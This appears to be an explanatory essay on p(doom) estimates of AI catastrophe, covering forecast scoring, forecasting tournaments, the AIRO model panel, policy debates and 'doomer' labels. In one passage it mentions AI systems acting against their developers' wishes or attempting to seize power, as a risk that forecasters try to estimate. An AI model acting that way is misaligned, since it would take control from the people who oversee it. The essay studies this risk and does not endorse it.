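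### After September

The publicity prompted other people to announce their own estimates. On 9 September the developer of 15.ai, a website that generates speech, posted a p(doom) of less than 1%. A day later the developer instead posted "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI) < 1%", specifying the outcome, cause and deadline. In October, Irving gave an estimate of 50% and Aaronson gave 5–50%.

In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to criticise the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is compatible with the 25% he had given a year earlier, because a personal estimate can include a guess about those choices. But people who heard only the 25% couldn't tell how much of that risk he thought could still be prevented.

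## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be tested?

Nobody who announced a p(doom) in the autumn of 2026 could point to earlier p(doom) estimates that had proved accurate. Weather forecasters can point to accurate past forecasts of rain, and good political forecasters can do the same for elections, even though each election happens only once.

### Keeping score of ordinary forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years studying how well experts predict political and economic events. Harford explains that Tetlock realised early on that many of their forecasts were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. Someone who says that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis" hasn't defined a currency crisis or given a date, and can claim to have been right after almost any bad month. Tetlock therefore tied each forecast to something objective, set a deadline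 and waited. From 2011 a US intelligence research agency ran a large tournament using forecasts of this kind. Tetlock's team won, and its most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters.

The wording of a question can decide the result. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that works with Tetlock, asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Keeping to the original wording matters because if people could reinterpret the question afterwards, they could all claim to have been right.

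Once the answers are in, a scoring rule turns them into a grade. The best-known rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose two forecasters answer three questions:

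| Question | Dana | Erik | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the prime minister resign by 30 June? | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| Will inflation be above 4% in May? | 30% | 0% | No |
| Will the two countries sign a treaty this year? | 10% | 60% | No |

- Dana: (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.047
- Erik: (0² + 0² + 0.6²) / 3 = 0.12

Erik was exactly right twice and still did worse, because squaring the errors penalizes one large error more than several small ones. Forecasters also expect the best score, which is the lowest, when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who is 70% sure of an event expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

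Judging a forecaster takes more than three questions, but a few hundred are enough. As the Cosmos Institute essay points out, a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because that person has proved well calibrated on many other questions. People trust the new number because it comes from the same person using the same methods.

### What goes wrong with extinction

"Will AI have killed every human by the end of 2036?" is a clear question with a deadline, so it meets Tetlock's requirements for wording. But it is hard to find a starting point for the estimate and to score it afterwards.

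Most risk estimates start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. To estimate how likely you are to crash, an insurer looks at crashes among drivers of your age in your city. Choosing the cases always takes some judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) suggest that using different data might change a car-accident estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Tetlock has argued that even events that look unique belong to some reference class. No country had left the euro when Greece came close in 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

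People have tried the same thing with AI, using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They contrast AI with asteroids, which have never wiped out humanity either. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, whereas there has been no comparable series of small AI takeovers. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help to show how much dust would ruin the world's harvests after an impact.

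The problem remains even if p(doom) is a credence. The Cosmos Institute essay cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that anyone who gives a probability to a one-off event still has to decide what kind of event it is. Human extinction caused by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a disaster that wipes out a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description leads to a different number, and there is no rule for choosing among them.

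We also can't run repeated trials, because we have only one planet and couldn't use it again after a catastrophe. If 29 planets like ours had each built advanced AI and all of them had survived, we could be fairly confident that the risk was below 10%, because if the risk were 10% for each planet, the chance that all 29 would survive would be less than 5%.

If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.0001. If it doesn't, the first person has the better score, 0.81 against 0.98. Anyone alive to check will therefore find that the more optimistic forecaster scored better, whatever the real danger was.

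Survival does provide a little evidence. It is 99% likely on the second person's view and 90% likely on the first's, so an observer who had thought them equally credible should now favour the second by 52 to 48. Survival is much stronger evidence against high estimates with a deadline. If somebody gives doom by 2030 a 95% chance and 2031 arrives as usual, they gave the actual outcome only a 5% chance. The Cosmos Institute essay implies that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong. That is right for 30% but too strong for 95% with a deadline. However, many of the highest public estimates have no deadline.

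### Does a good record elsewhere help?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if nobody can score an extinction forecast, the forecaster's record on other questions is not a good substitute. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections probably has little to do with aliens. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post by someone who usually defers to forecasters, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser. The review found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long ranges.

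Narayanan and Kapoor's second, mathematical argument compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%. The second forecaster exaggerates every rare danger, sometimes enormously, but the two will have nearly identical scores because most questions aren't about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

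The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only events with a true probability below 1% separate the two forecasters, so about a thousand questions on such events would be enough. Someone who says 1% about things that really happen once in a million times could be detected even sooner, because if 1% were right, at least one of 300 such events would happen about 95% of the time. So people can detect exaggeration of rare dangers when they have many rare dangers to ask about, such as failures of individual machines. The first argument still applies, because a forecaster who is good at machine failures may know nothing about superintelligence.

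### Can anyone act on a number like this?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, and they don't mind AI companies using such forecasts privately, but they object to governments using them. A state that restricts the release of open AI models, for instance, disadvantages people who could benefit from them, and owes those people a justification that doesn't depend on a belief they could reasonably reject. Somebody's intuition that the risk is 10% doesn't meet that standard. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. That would be a good reply to someone who thought unique events had no probabilities, but it doesn't give a company a reason to obey such a restriction.

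A reader of the essay made a better reply, that uncertainty about the risk doesn't favour a low estimate over a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One can know that a policy increases a risk without knowing how large the risk was, but their claim needs at least as much defence as the ones they criticise. They say that Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist. Their threshold is therefore around 0.015%, which is a judgement about the size of the risk.

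Many defenders of p(doom) say that everyone who makes a decision implies a probability, even if they don't state it. If a government could pay $1 billion to remove all risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and it cares only about the expected cost, refusing to pay makes sense only if it thinks the risk is below 0.1%. On this view, stating the probability simply lets others argue with it.

The Cosmos Institute essay answers that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible steps, and wait for observable milestones before spending more. This shows that a decision rarely depends on an exact figure. But someone still has to decide that pandemics deserve more preparation than alien landings, and it is hard to see how they could do that without a rough idea of which is more likely.

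A rough estimate may be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.5%. Someone who can say only that the risk is between 1% and 20% should support the rule, even though the top of that range is twenty times the bottom. If the rule were worth adopting only above 5%, the same range wouldn't show whether to support it. The decision is harder when opponents reject the bottom of the range. If they think 0.001% is just as reasonable as 1%, a range that covers both views won't help at either threshold.

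In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman also defends using probabilities for such events in policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, and had helped run the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. A summary attached to the essay adds that probabilities let people track who has predicted AI progress accurately, and that they work alongside scenarios and predictions in words. These are good reasons to put numbers on AI progress, which people can check within a few years, but weaker reasons to put one on extinction.

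Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that a well-known researcher's figure depends on their reputation, not data. The chance of dying in a plane crash can be estimated from over a century of aviation records, but no such records exist for AI extinction. She also makes the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. A database of such incidents had more than 1,600 entries by September 2026.

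Shendruk is right that nobody measured the 10% in Hubinger's post, but some hunches are better informed than others. She goes too far when she writes that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's and that averaging guesses achieves nothing. On the questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025, members of the public did much worse than the participants, and combining forecasts made them considerably more accurate. Those questions were short-range, so Shendruk could still be right about extinction.

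Much of the disagreement is about whether checking parts of the argument tells you anything about the whole. The Cosmos Institute essay distinguishes "proximate" claims, such as how often a model behaves deceptively in a test, from the "ultimate" claim that AI will kill everyone. During the Covid pandemic, people fed hospital data into models and compared the predictions with actual deaths, but nobody has a tested model that turns laboratory failures into a probability of extinction. Someone who has written down a chain of steps, as Carlsmith did, can replace the estimates for the early steps with facts as they arrive. The last steps, in which a loss of control becomes permanent, will still be guesses after the earlier ones are settled.

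### Do alarming estimates run too high?

Tim Tyler complained in 2010 that the people who join organisations to prevent doom are the ones who think it likely. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI researchers, who often chose their field because they believed AI would change the world, and about forecasters, whose community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment in parts of the AI safety community.

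There is a separate problem with choosing the most alarming danger from a list, even if the person doing the choosing is completely unbiased. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%. For each one, a researcher is equally likely to guess ten times too low, exactly right, or ten times too high. The errors have no overall tendency to exaggerate, but the chance that at least one of the ten guesses is ten times too high is

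1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

The danger at the top of the researcher's list will therefore nearly always have an estimate of 1%, ten times its true probability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value. The effect is worst for the dangers people know least about, because estimates of those have the largest errors, and AI is plausibly one of them. Newspapers select in the same way when they quote the expert with the most frightening estimate.

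It is unclear how much anyone should lower their p(doom) because of this. In the example all ten dangers were equally likely, so only errors could put one at the top. If AI is far more dangerous than asteroids or volcanoes, it will top the list even without errors. Working out a correction requires knowing how large people's errors usually are, and nobody knows that for extinction. People may also underestimate a danger because it sounds like science fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave underestimates aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high numbers.

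They also suspect that the scoring rules lead forecasters to give higher probabilities. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% about something that then happens, so a forecaster who isn't sure has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. But someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% should give the average, which is 2.8%. The danger is that people who hear 2.8% will think the forecaster has a good reason to believe the risk is about that size.

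### Forecasting what depends on our own choices

The risk from AI, unlike an asteroid's path, depends on what people think about it, because they decide whether to build AI and how carefully. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this made probability estimates useless for policy. With an asteroid, you can compare the risk if nobody does anything with the risk if somebody tries to deflect it. With AI, if nobody does anything, there is no AI and no risk. Christiano had already doubted that building AI with "no effort" at safety had a clear meaning.

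Some philosophers argue more generally that you can't sensibly give a probability to your own choice while you are still making it. If a head of government says there is a 60% chance that her government will ban superintelligence, we might reply that she should make the decision instead of predicting it.

Most people, though, can forecast other people's choices like any other event. A voter can forecast an election despite having a vote in it, and a researcher at one AI company can forecast what the other companies will do. The few people with real influence can instead give conditional probabilities, one for the outcome if they act and another if they don't. Conditional probabilities also solve the problem of a warning that seems false because it worked. If a forecaster says there is a 20% risk without a ban, and the government responds with a ban, everyone's survival shouldn't count against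 the 20%.

Conditional probabilities can mislead people about cause and effect. Alexander (2026) illustrates this with an election in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A forecaster might say that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy would make voters turn to them. Similarly, governments might pause AI development only after a frightening accident. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures with a pause than in futures without one, even if the pause itself made everyone safer. To estimate the effect of a pause, a forecaster would have to compare futures that are identical until the decision on whether to pause.

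The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times. This could show whether a forecaster can tell causes from coincidences, but not how a real government would behave.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialised in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity. They answered questions alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Many of the 172 questions had short deadlines, while others were about the year 2100.

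The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. If you believe the others are thinking hard and answering honestly, your best guess at their answer should be close to your best guess at the truth. In earlier research on the effects of Covid policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because if more effort doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth, a participant might as well guess whatever figure everyone has heard. Future participants could copy the medians this tournament published.

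The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote those for AI. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

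The AI experts gave AI extinction a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. They also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments with people they had never met. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

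Besides expertise, the groups differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

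The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12%. This time the organisers asked both sides to look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds.

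These exercises are good evidence of what well-informed people believe, and they make it unlikely that the two sides disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments, but they can't show which side is right. We also can't be sure how firmly participants held their figures, because the organisers didn't check whether they were subject to the wording effect that changed college graduates' estimates almost a million-fold.

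### Checking the tournament's short-term answers

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the answers about AI surprised both groups. In the table below, MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests academic knowledge and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The last row covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

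| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the gold medal as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

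The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. One reason their accuracy was similar is that both were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also finds almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

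The results weaken one reason for being relaxed about AI, the belief that powerful AI is a long way off. But when the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of AI extinction more than quadrupled and still reached only about 1%. Most of their optimism must have come from other beliefs, such as that people would keep control of AGI or that killing every human is extremely difficult. No test score could have shown whether they were right about that.

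The check has also made superforecasters look less special than their name suggests. The whole group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical participant's, but individual participants did no better than a simple program that continued existing trends. Superforecasters have kept underestimating AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. Todd said his own forecasts were also too slow.

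More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Asking AI instead

Tetlock's colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have since begun using AI for part of the forecasting. On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO asks four of the most capable AI models, each from a different family, for the probability of various disasters. The models search the web and submit their figures with a short explanation, and AIRO takes the median. The process runs every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so the estimates can change with the news.

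The launch figures were for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe (AIRO) | Catastrophe from any cause (AIRO) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Harford's figure for 2030 matches this table, but his figure of less than 5% by 2050 doesn't. The 2050 figure may have fallen in a later weekly run, or he may have made a mistake. The figure could easily change, because the four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A panel of human experts who answered a similar question in May and June gave 2% by 2050.

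None of these is a probability of extinction. The 2008 Oxford survey gave the same probability for extinction from AI as for a billion deaths from it, and if that ratio is right, AIRO's 6% implies a 6% risk of extinction. The survey's ratio for natural pandemics was one to a hundred, which would make the risk 0.06%. The launch post could confuse readers by comparing its figures with Amodei's 25%. It describes that number as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, but Amodei had mentioned neither extinction nor a date.

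The case for trusting the models rests on their record on other questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander reports two weaknesses. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress, as humans do. In the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI went on to solve one. This matters for AIRO because its models' risk estimates rise when they assume faster progress. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than it had forecast, the estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47%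 to about 0.67%.

AIRO also covers much smaller disasters, starting at around a thousand deaths or the equivalent in economic damage. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Smaller disasters happen often enough for people to score the forecasts, and as Harford notes, we might learn something from them about the larger ones. If the models gave a 5% probability to each of a hundred such events and twenty of them happened, we would have good reason to think the models underestimated the risk of AI accidents in general.

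Whether that applies to extinction depends on the causes. A thousand deaths from a faulty program in a power grid would tell us little about whether an AI system would try to seize power. Serious incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes would tell us more, and AIRO tracks those separately. Even then, a takeover that people stopped would be limited evidence about the chance of one they couldn't stop, which is what matters for p(doom).

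The human panel has made a similar forecast that people will be able to check fairly soon. The experts gave a 62% chance, and the superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. The panel most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

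## What does stating the number do in arguments and decisions?

People ask each other for a p(doom) even though nobody can yet test one. Marcus recalled in a 2023 essay that the icebreaker at a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area was to say your name and give your p(doom). Economists use the same kind of number in calculations about whether to build advanced AI and how much to spend on making it safe. A rough guess is good enough for an icebreaker, but anyone doing a calculation also has to know exactly which event the guess refers to.

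### King's case for dropping the term

In a January 2024 LessWrong post, "Stop talking about p(doom)", Isaac King called p(doom) "an actively harmful term" and asked people worried about AI to stop using it. He described the post as speculation informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. He complained that nobody knows which outcome the number refers to. His other complaints were about persuasion and group loyalty.

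Most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI might kill everyone odd. King thought that someone who hears both at once will probably reject both, and that the conversation will turn to whether a figure like 30% means anything. Some of his opponents on Twitter ended up denying that probability theory was valid. He wrote that people who warned about nuclear war and climate change also made estimates, but mostly kept them in academic work. He suggested practising the use of probabilities on harmless subjects first ("60% I'll go to the party tonight") and telling general audiences something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

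One reader objected that this sentence invites the same argument, because a critic will say that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and it is hard to explain why AI is different without mentioning probabilities. King answered that it would at least be the critic who raised them. Coxon's thread used almost the same words and no probability, which gives King some support. But Hubinger's figure followed within hours, so it is hard to tell how much effect the thread would have had without it.

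Another reader thought numbers had made the warnings more respectable. Some people used to argue that even a tiny chance of extinction justified huge sacrifices, because so many future people might otherwise exist, and many listeners dismissed this as mathematical blackmail. Saying that the chance wasn't tiny was a better argument. King agreed, but thought "bad things are likely" would reach ordinary people better than "bad things are 50% likely". A third reader mentioned the Doomsday Clock, which worked because everyone understood it as a plea to politicians to change course, not as a measured probability.

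Words are a problem too, because people use them differently. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and something else to another. Someone who disliked the term as much as King did still thought it could help with this. Many AI safety researchers are cheerful and, if you ask about the risk, call it "high", as a climate scientist might. If you ask for a number, some of them turn out to think that you and your children will probably die.

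King also complained that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to, and that some people gave a high figure to fit in. Tyler had suspected organisations of exaggerating the danger to raise money, but people can also exaggerate to win their friends' approval. A reader replied that believing AI may kill everyone sets a person apart far more than any term does. King thought people react more to phrases than to ideas, and gave the example of Republicans who accept drug legalisation when someone presents it in right-wing language. Neither King nor the reader had any data. Researchers could test the term's effect by describing the same risk to two randomly assigned groups, using "p(doom)" with only one of them, and comparing how many people in each took the risk seriously.

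### Shapira's reply, and a better question

Liron Shapira asks "What's Your P(Doom)?" as a regular segment of *Doom Debates*. Responding to a LessWrong post that called the term a dumb meme, he granted that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if nearly everyone agreed the answer was between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. They dispute what the probability means or give a figure such as 0.1%.

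Shapira estimates that the answer gives him only about one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry, but he considers it very useful. He points to a debate between physicist Max Tegmark and policy analyst Dean Ball, which he thought became much clearer once Tegmark gave a figure of more than 90% and Ball gave one of less than 0.1%. He thinks most of their policy disagreement followed from that gap.

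A person's view on regulation may follow from their p(doom), but it can also influence the number, because someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to settle on a low one. The figures are most useful if somebody asks for the reasoning behind them. One participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament found it frustrating to argue about a carefully defined p(doom), but learned from doing so that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century. Another defender of the number said that people tend to treat a danger as either real or not real, so getting them to argue about a percentage is already progress.

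The post that Shapira was answering also criticized the use of p(doom) for encouraging fatalism. Its author imagined telling his wife that he saw an 8% chance of their divorcing within five years. She might reasonably take this as a sign that he doubted the marriage and answer with 14%, which would alarm him. The head of an AI company who predicts that rivals will never slow down may likewise be telling them that the company won't either. The opposite mistake happens when people give a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to be careful, and their listeners conclude that no care is needed. A conditional figure, such as "5% if governments act and 40% if they don't", would avoid both mistakes.

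Yudkowsky suggested that instead of trading p(doom) figures, people ask each other what minimum policy they think would be enough to prevent extinction. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up dates for the arrival of AGI at parties, only for them to invent p(doom), which he compared to "some sort of weird astrological sign". Readers found his question harder to answer than the one about p(doom). It doesn't specify whose policy it is or how much risk may remain afterwards, and one reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

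Still, another reader reported that an argument about free speech had gone nowhere until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and then he and his opponent quickly agreed. A policy question can help people reach agreement even if nobody answers it precisely. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he declined, explaining that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

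### "Doomer", and Bensinger's four bands

People also use the figure to sort each other into camps. The best-known label is "doomer", and AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three groups the word might describe. The first thinks extinction by AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, the second thinks it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and the third thinks it is inevitable. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so they are doomers in the first sense even though they run AI companies. Hardly anyone is a doomer in the third sense, although the word often has that meaning in arguments about climate change.

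People often use the label "doomer" as an insult. Field gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of the name-calling in a debate that has "begun to turn tribal". Marcus doesn't consider himself a doomer, but he objects to the ridicule and points out that half a century ago people mocked those who worried about the climate.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "doomer" even when nobody means it unkindly. The word describes a kind of person, so someone who has accepted it may find it harder to change their mind than someone who only says "given the evidence I have, I think this is likely". Most people who get the label didn't choose it, and it sounds like "boomer", which is usually dismissive. The writer had assumed that a doomer was anyone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but asked around at a party and heard several other definitions.

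The camps don't match the numbers very well either. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* says "doomers" often give figures above 95% or 99%, while "worriers" range from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. Doomers in this sense are very confident in one account of how AI will develop. Worriers are less sure, and they can favor opposite policies. Some want to push ahead with AGI research because they think nobody can learn to control such systems otherwise, and others think pushing ahead endangers everyone.

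Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, proposed replacing "doomer" with four names based on p(doom). The examples below come from a list of estimates that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023).

| Bensinger's name | p(doom) | Examples from Alexander's list |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Below 2% | None |
| AGI-wary | 2–20% | Scott Aaronson (2%), the philosopher Will MacAskill (3%), Paul Christiano (10–20%) |
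| AGI-alarmed | 20–80% | The average person working on AI alignment (30%), the forecaster Eli Lifland (35%) |
| AGI-grim | Above 80% | Yudkowsky (above 90%) |

These names are less insulting and more precise than "doomer", but they haven't caught on. They also don't make an ambiguous number any clearer. Christiano is AGI-wary if doom means that most humans die (20% or less) and AGI-alarmed if it means that humanity irreversibly messes up its future (46%). Hinton also falls into one or the other of these bands depending on whether he allows for other people's opinions. Bensinger suggested separate names for views about whether and when to build AGI, because "doomer" mixes those views with views about the risk.

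### Does exchanging figures avoid the real conversation?

Harford doubts that most forecasts are meant to inform decisions. Some are small talk, which he calls "a kind of cognitive snack food", and others are bids for attention or a way to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be about the wrong thing. He retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their total might have been exactly right, but they hadn't considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles, and Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

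A correct p(doom) would have the same limitation. If somebody proved that the figure was 10%, governments still wouldn't know whether to prepare for a sudden takeover, an engineered virus or a slow loss of control. Harford thinks there are serious conversations to have about regulation, jobs, misinformation and preventing extinction, and he asks whether the "ritual exchange" of figures is a good way to start them or a way to avoid them.

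Stating the number can start an argument, but it doesn't always. Shapira's guests spend the rest of the programme defending their answers, whereas in an icebreaker the next person just gives another number.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, both prominent critics of AI hype, reject putting any probability on AI catastrophe because they think the estimates rest on fantasy. If they are right, arguing over 5% or 10% is pointless. But the two sides disagree about whether the danger is a fantasy. Ignoring the danger also implies that its probability is very low, and the more is at stake, the lower that probability has to be to justify ignoring it.

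### Gowers's eight million lives

Gowers gives a short calculation of what is at stake. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers wasn't as worried as Tsimerman, but he agreed, reasoning that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

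8.2 billion people × 0.001 = 8.2 million.

"Expected" here means an average over possible outcomes. The mathematicians would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everybody and would otherwise make no difference. The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would lower it by only 0.01 points and save about 820,000 lives in expectation.

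Gowers's calculation depends on how much p(doom) changes. A fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many lives as a fall from 1% to 0.9%. The starting figure matters only because it limits how far p(doom) can fall, so nobody can take 0.1 points off LeCun's 0.01%. Almost nobody quotes a figure for the size of the change. Gowers gives 0.1% as an example, and he says that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably reduce the risk by much more.

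One commenter on LessWrong guessed that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and worst things he could do with his life. He wanted to show that his choices hardly affect his forecast, and he is right. But by Gowers's arithmetic, even a thousandth of 0.01 percentage points would be worth about 820 lives.

### Englander's thresholds

Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, was writing his dissertation on how to calculate p(doom). In an email that Marcus quotes in his essay, Englander argued that "we only really care" about such a number when it bears on a particular decision. He explained how to proceed in a long comment under the essay.

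To use p(doom) in a decision, you first work out the thresholds at which you would choose differently. At a very low p(doom), you might not restrict AI at all because of the risk of catastrophe. At higher levels you would accept larger sacrifices, and at an extremely high level you might even consider bombing data centres. You then collect estimates and compare them with your thresholds. If the thresholds are 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies between them, you don't need a more precise number, because all the estimates lead to the same choice.

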